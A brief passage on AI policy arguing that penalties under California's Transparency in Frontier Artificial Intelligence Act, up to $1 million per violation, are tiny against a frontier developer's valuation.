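None of the current schemes penalises a developer for a false claim, so penalties have to come from the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed. Anthropic has an expected value of more than $1 trillion, so even the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than a millionth of that value.
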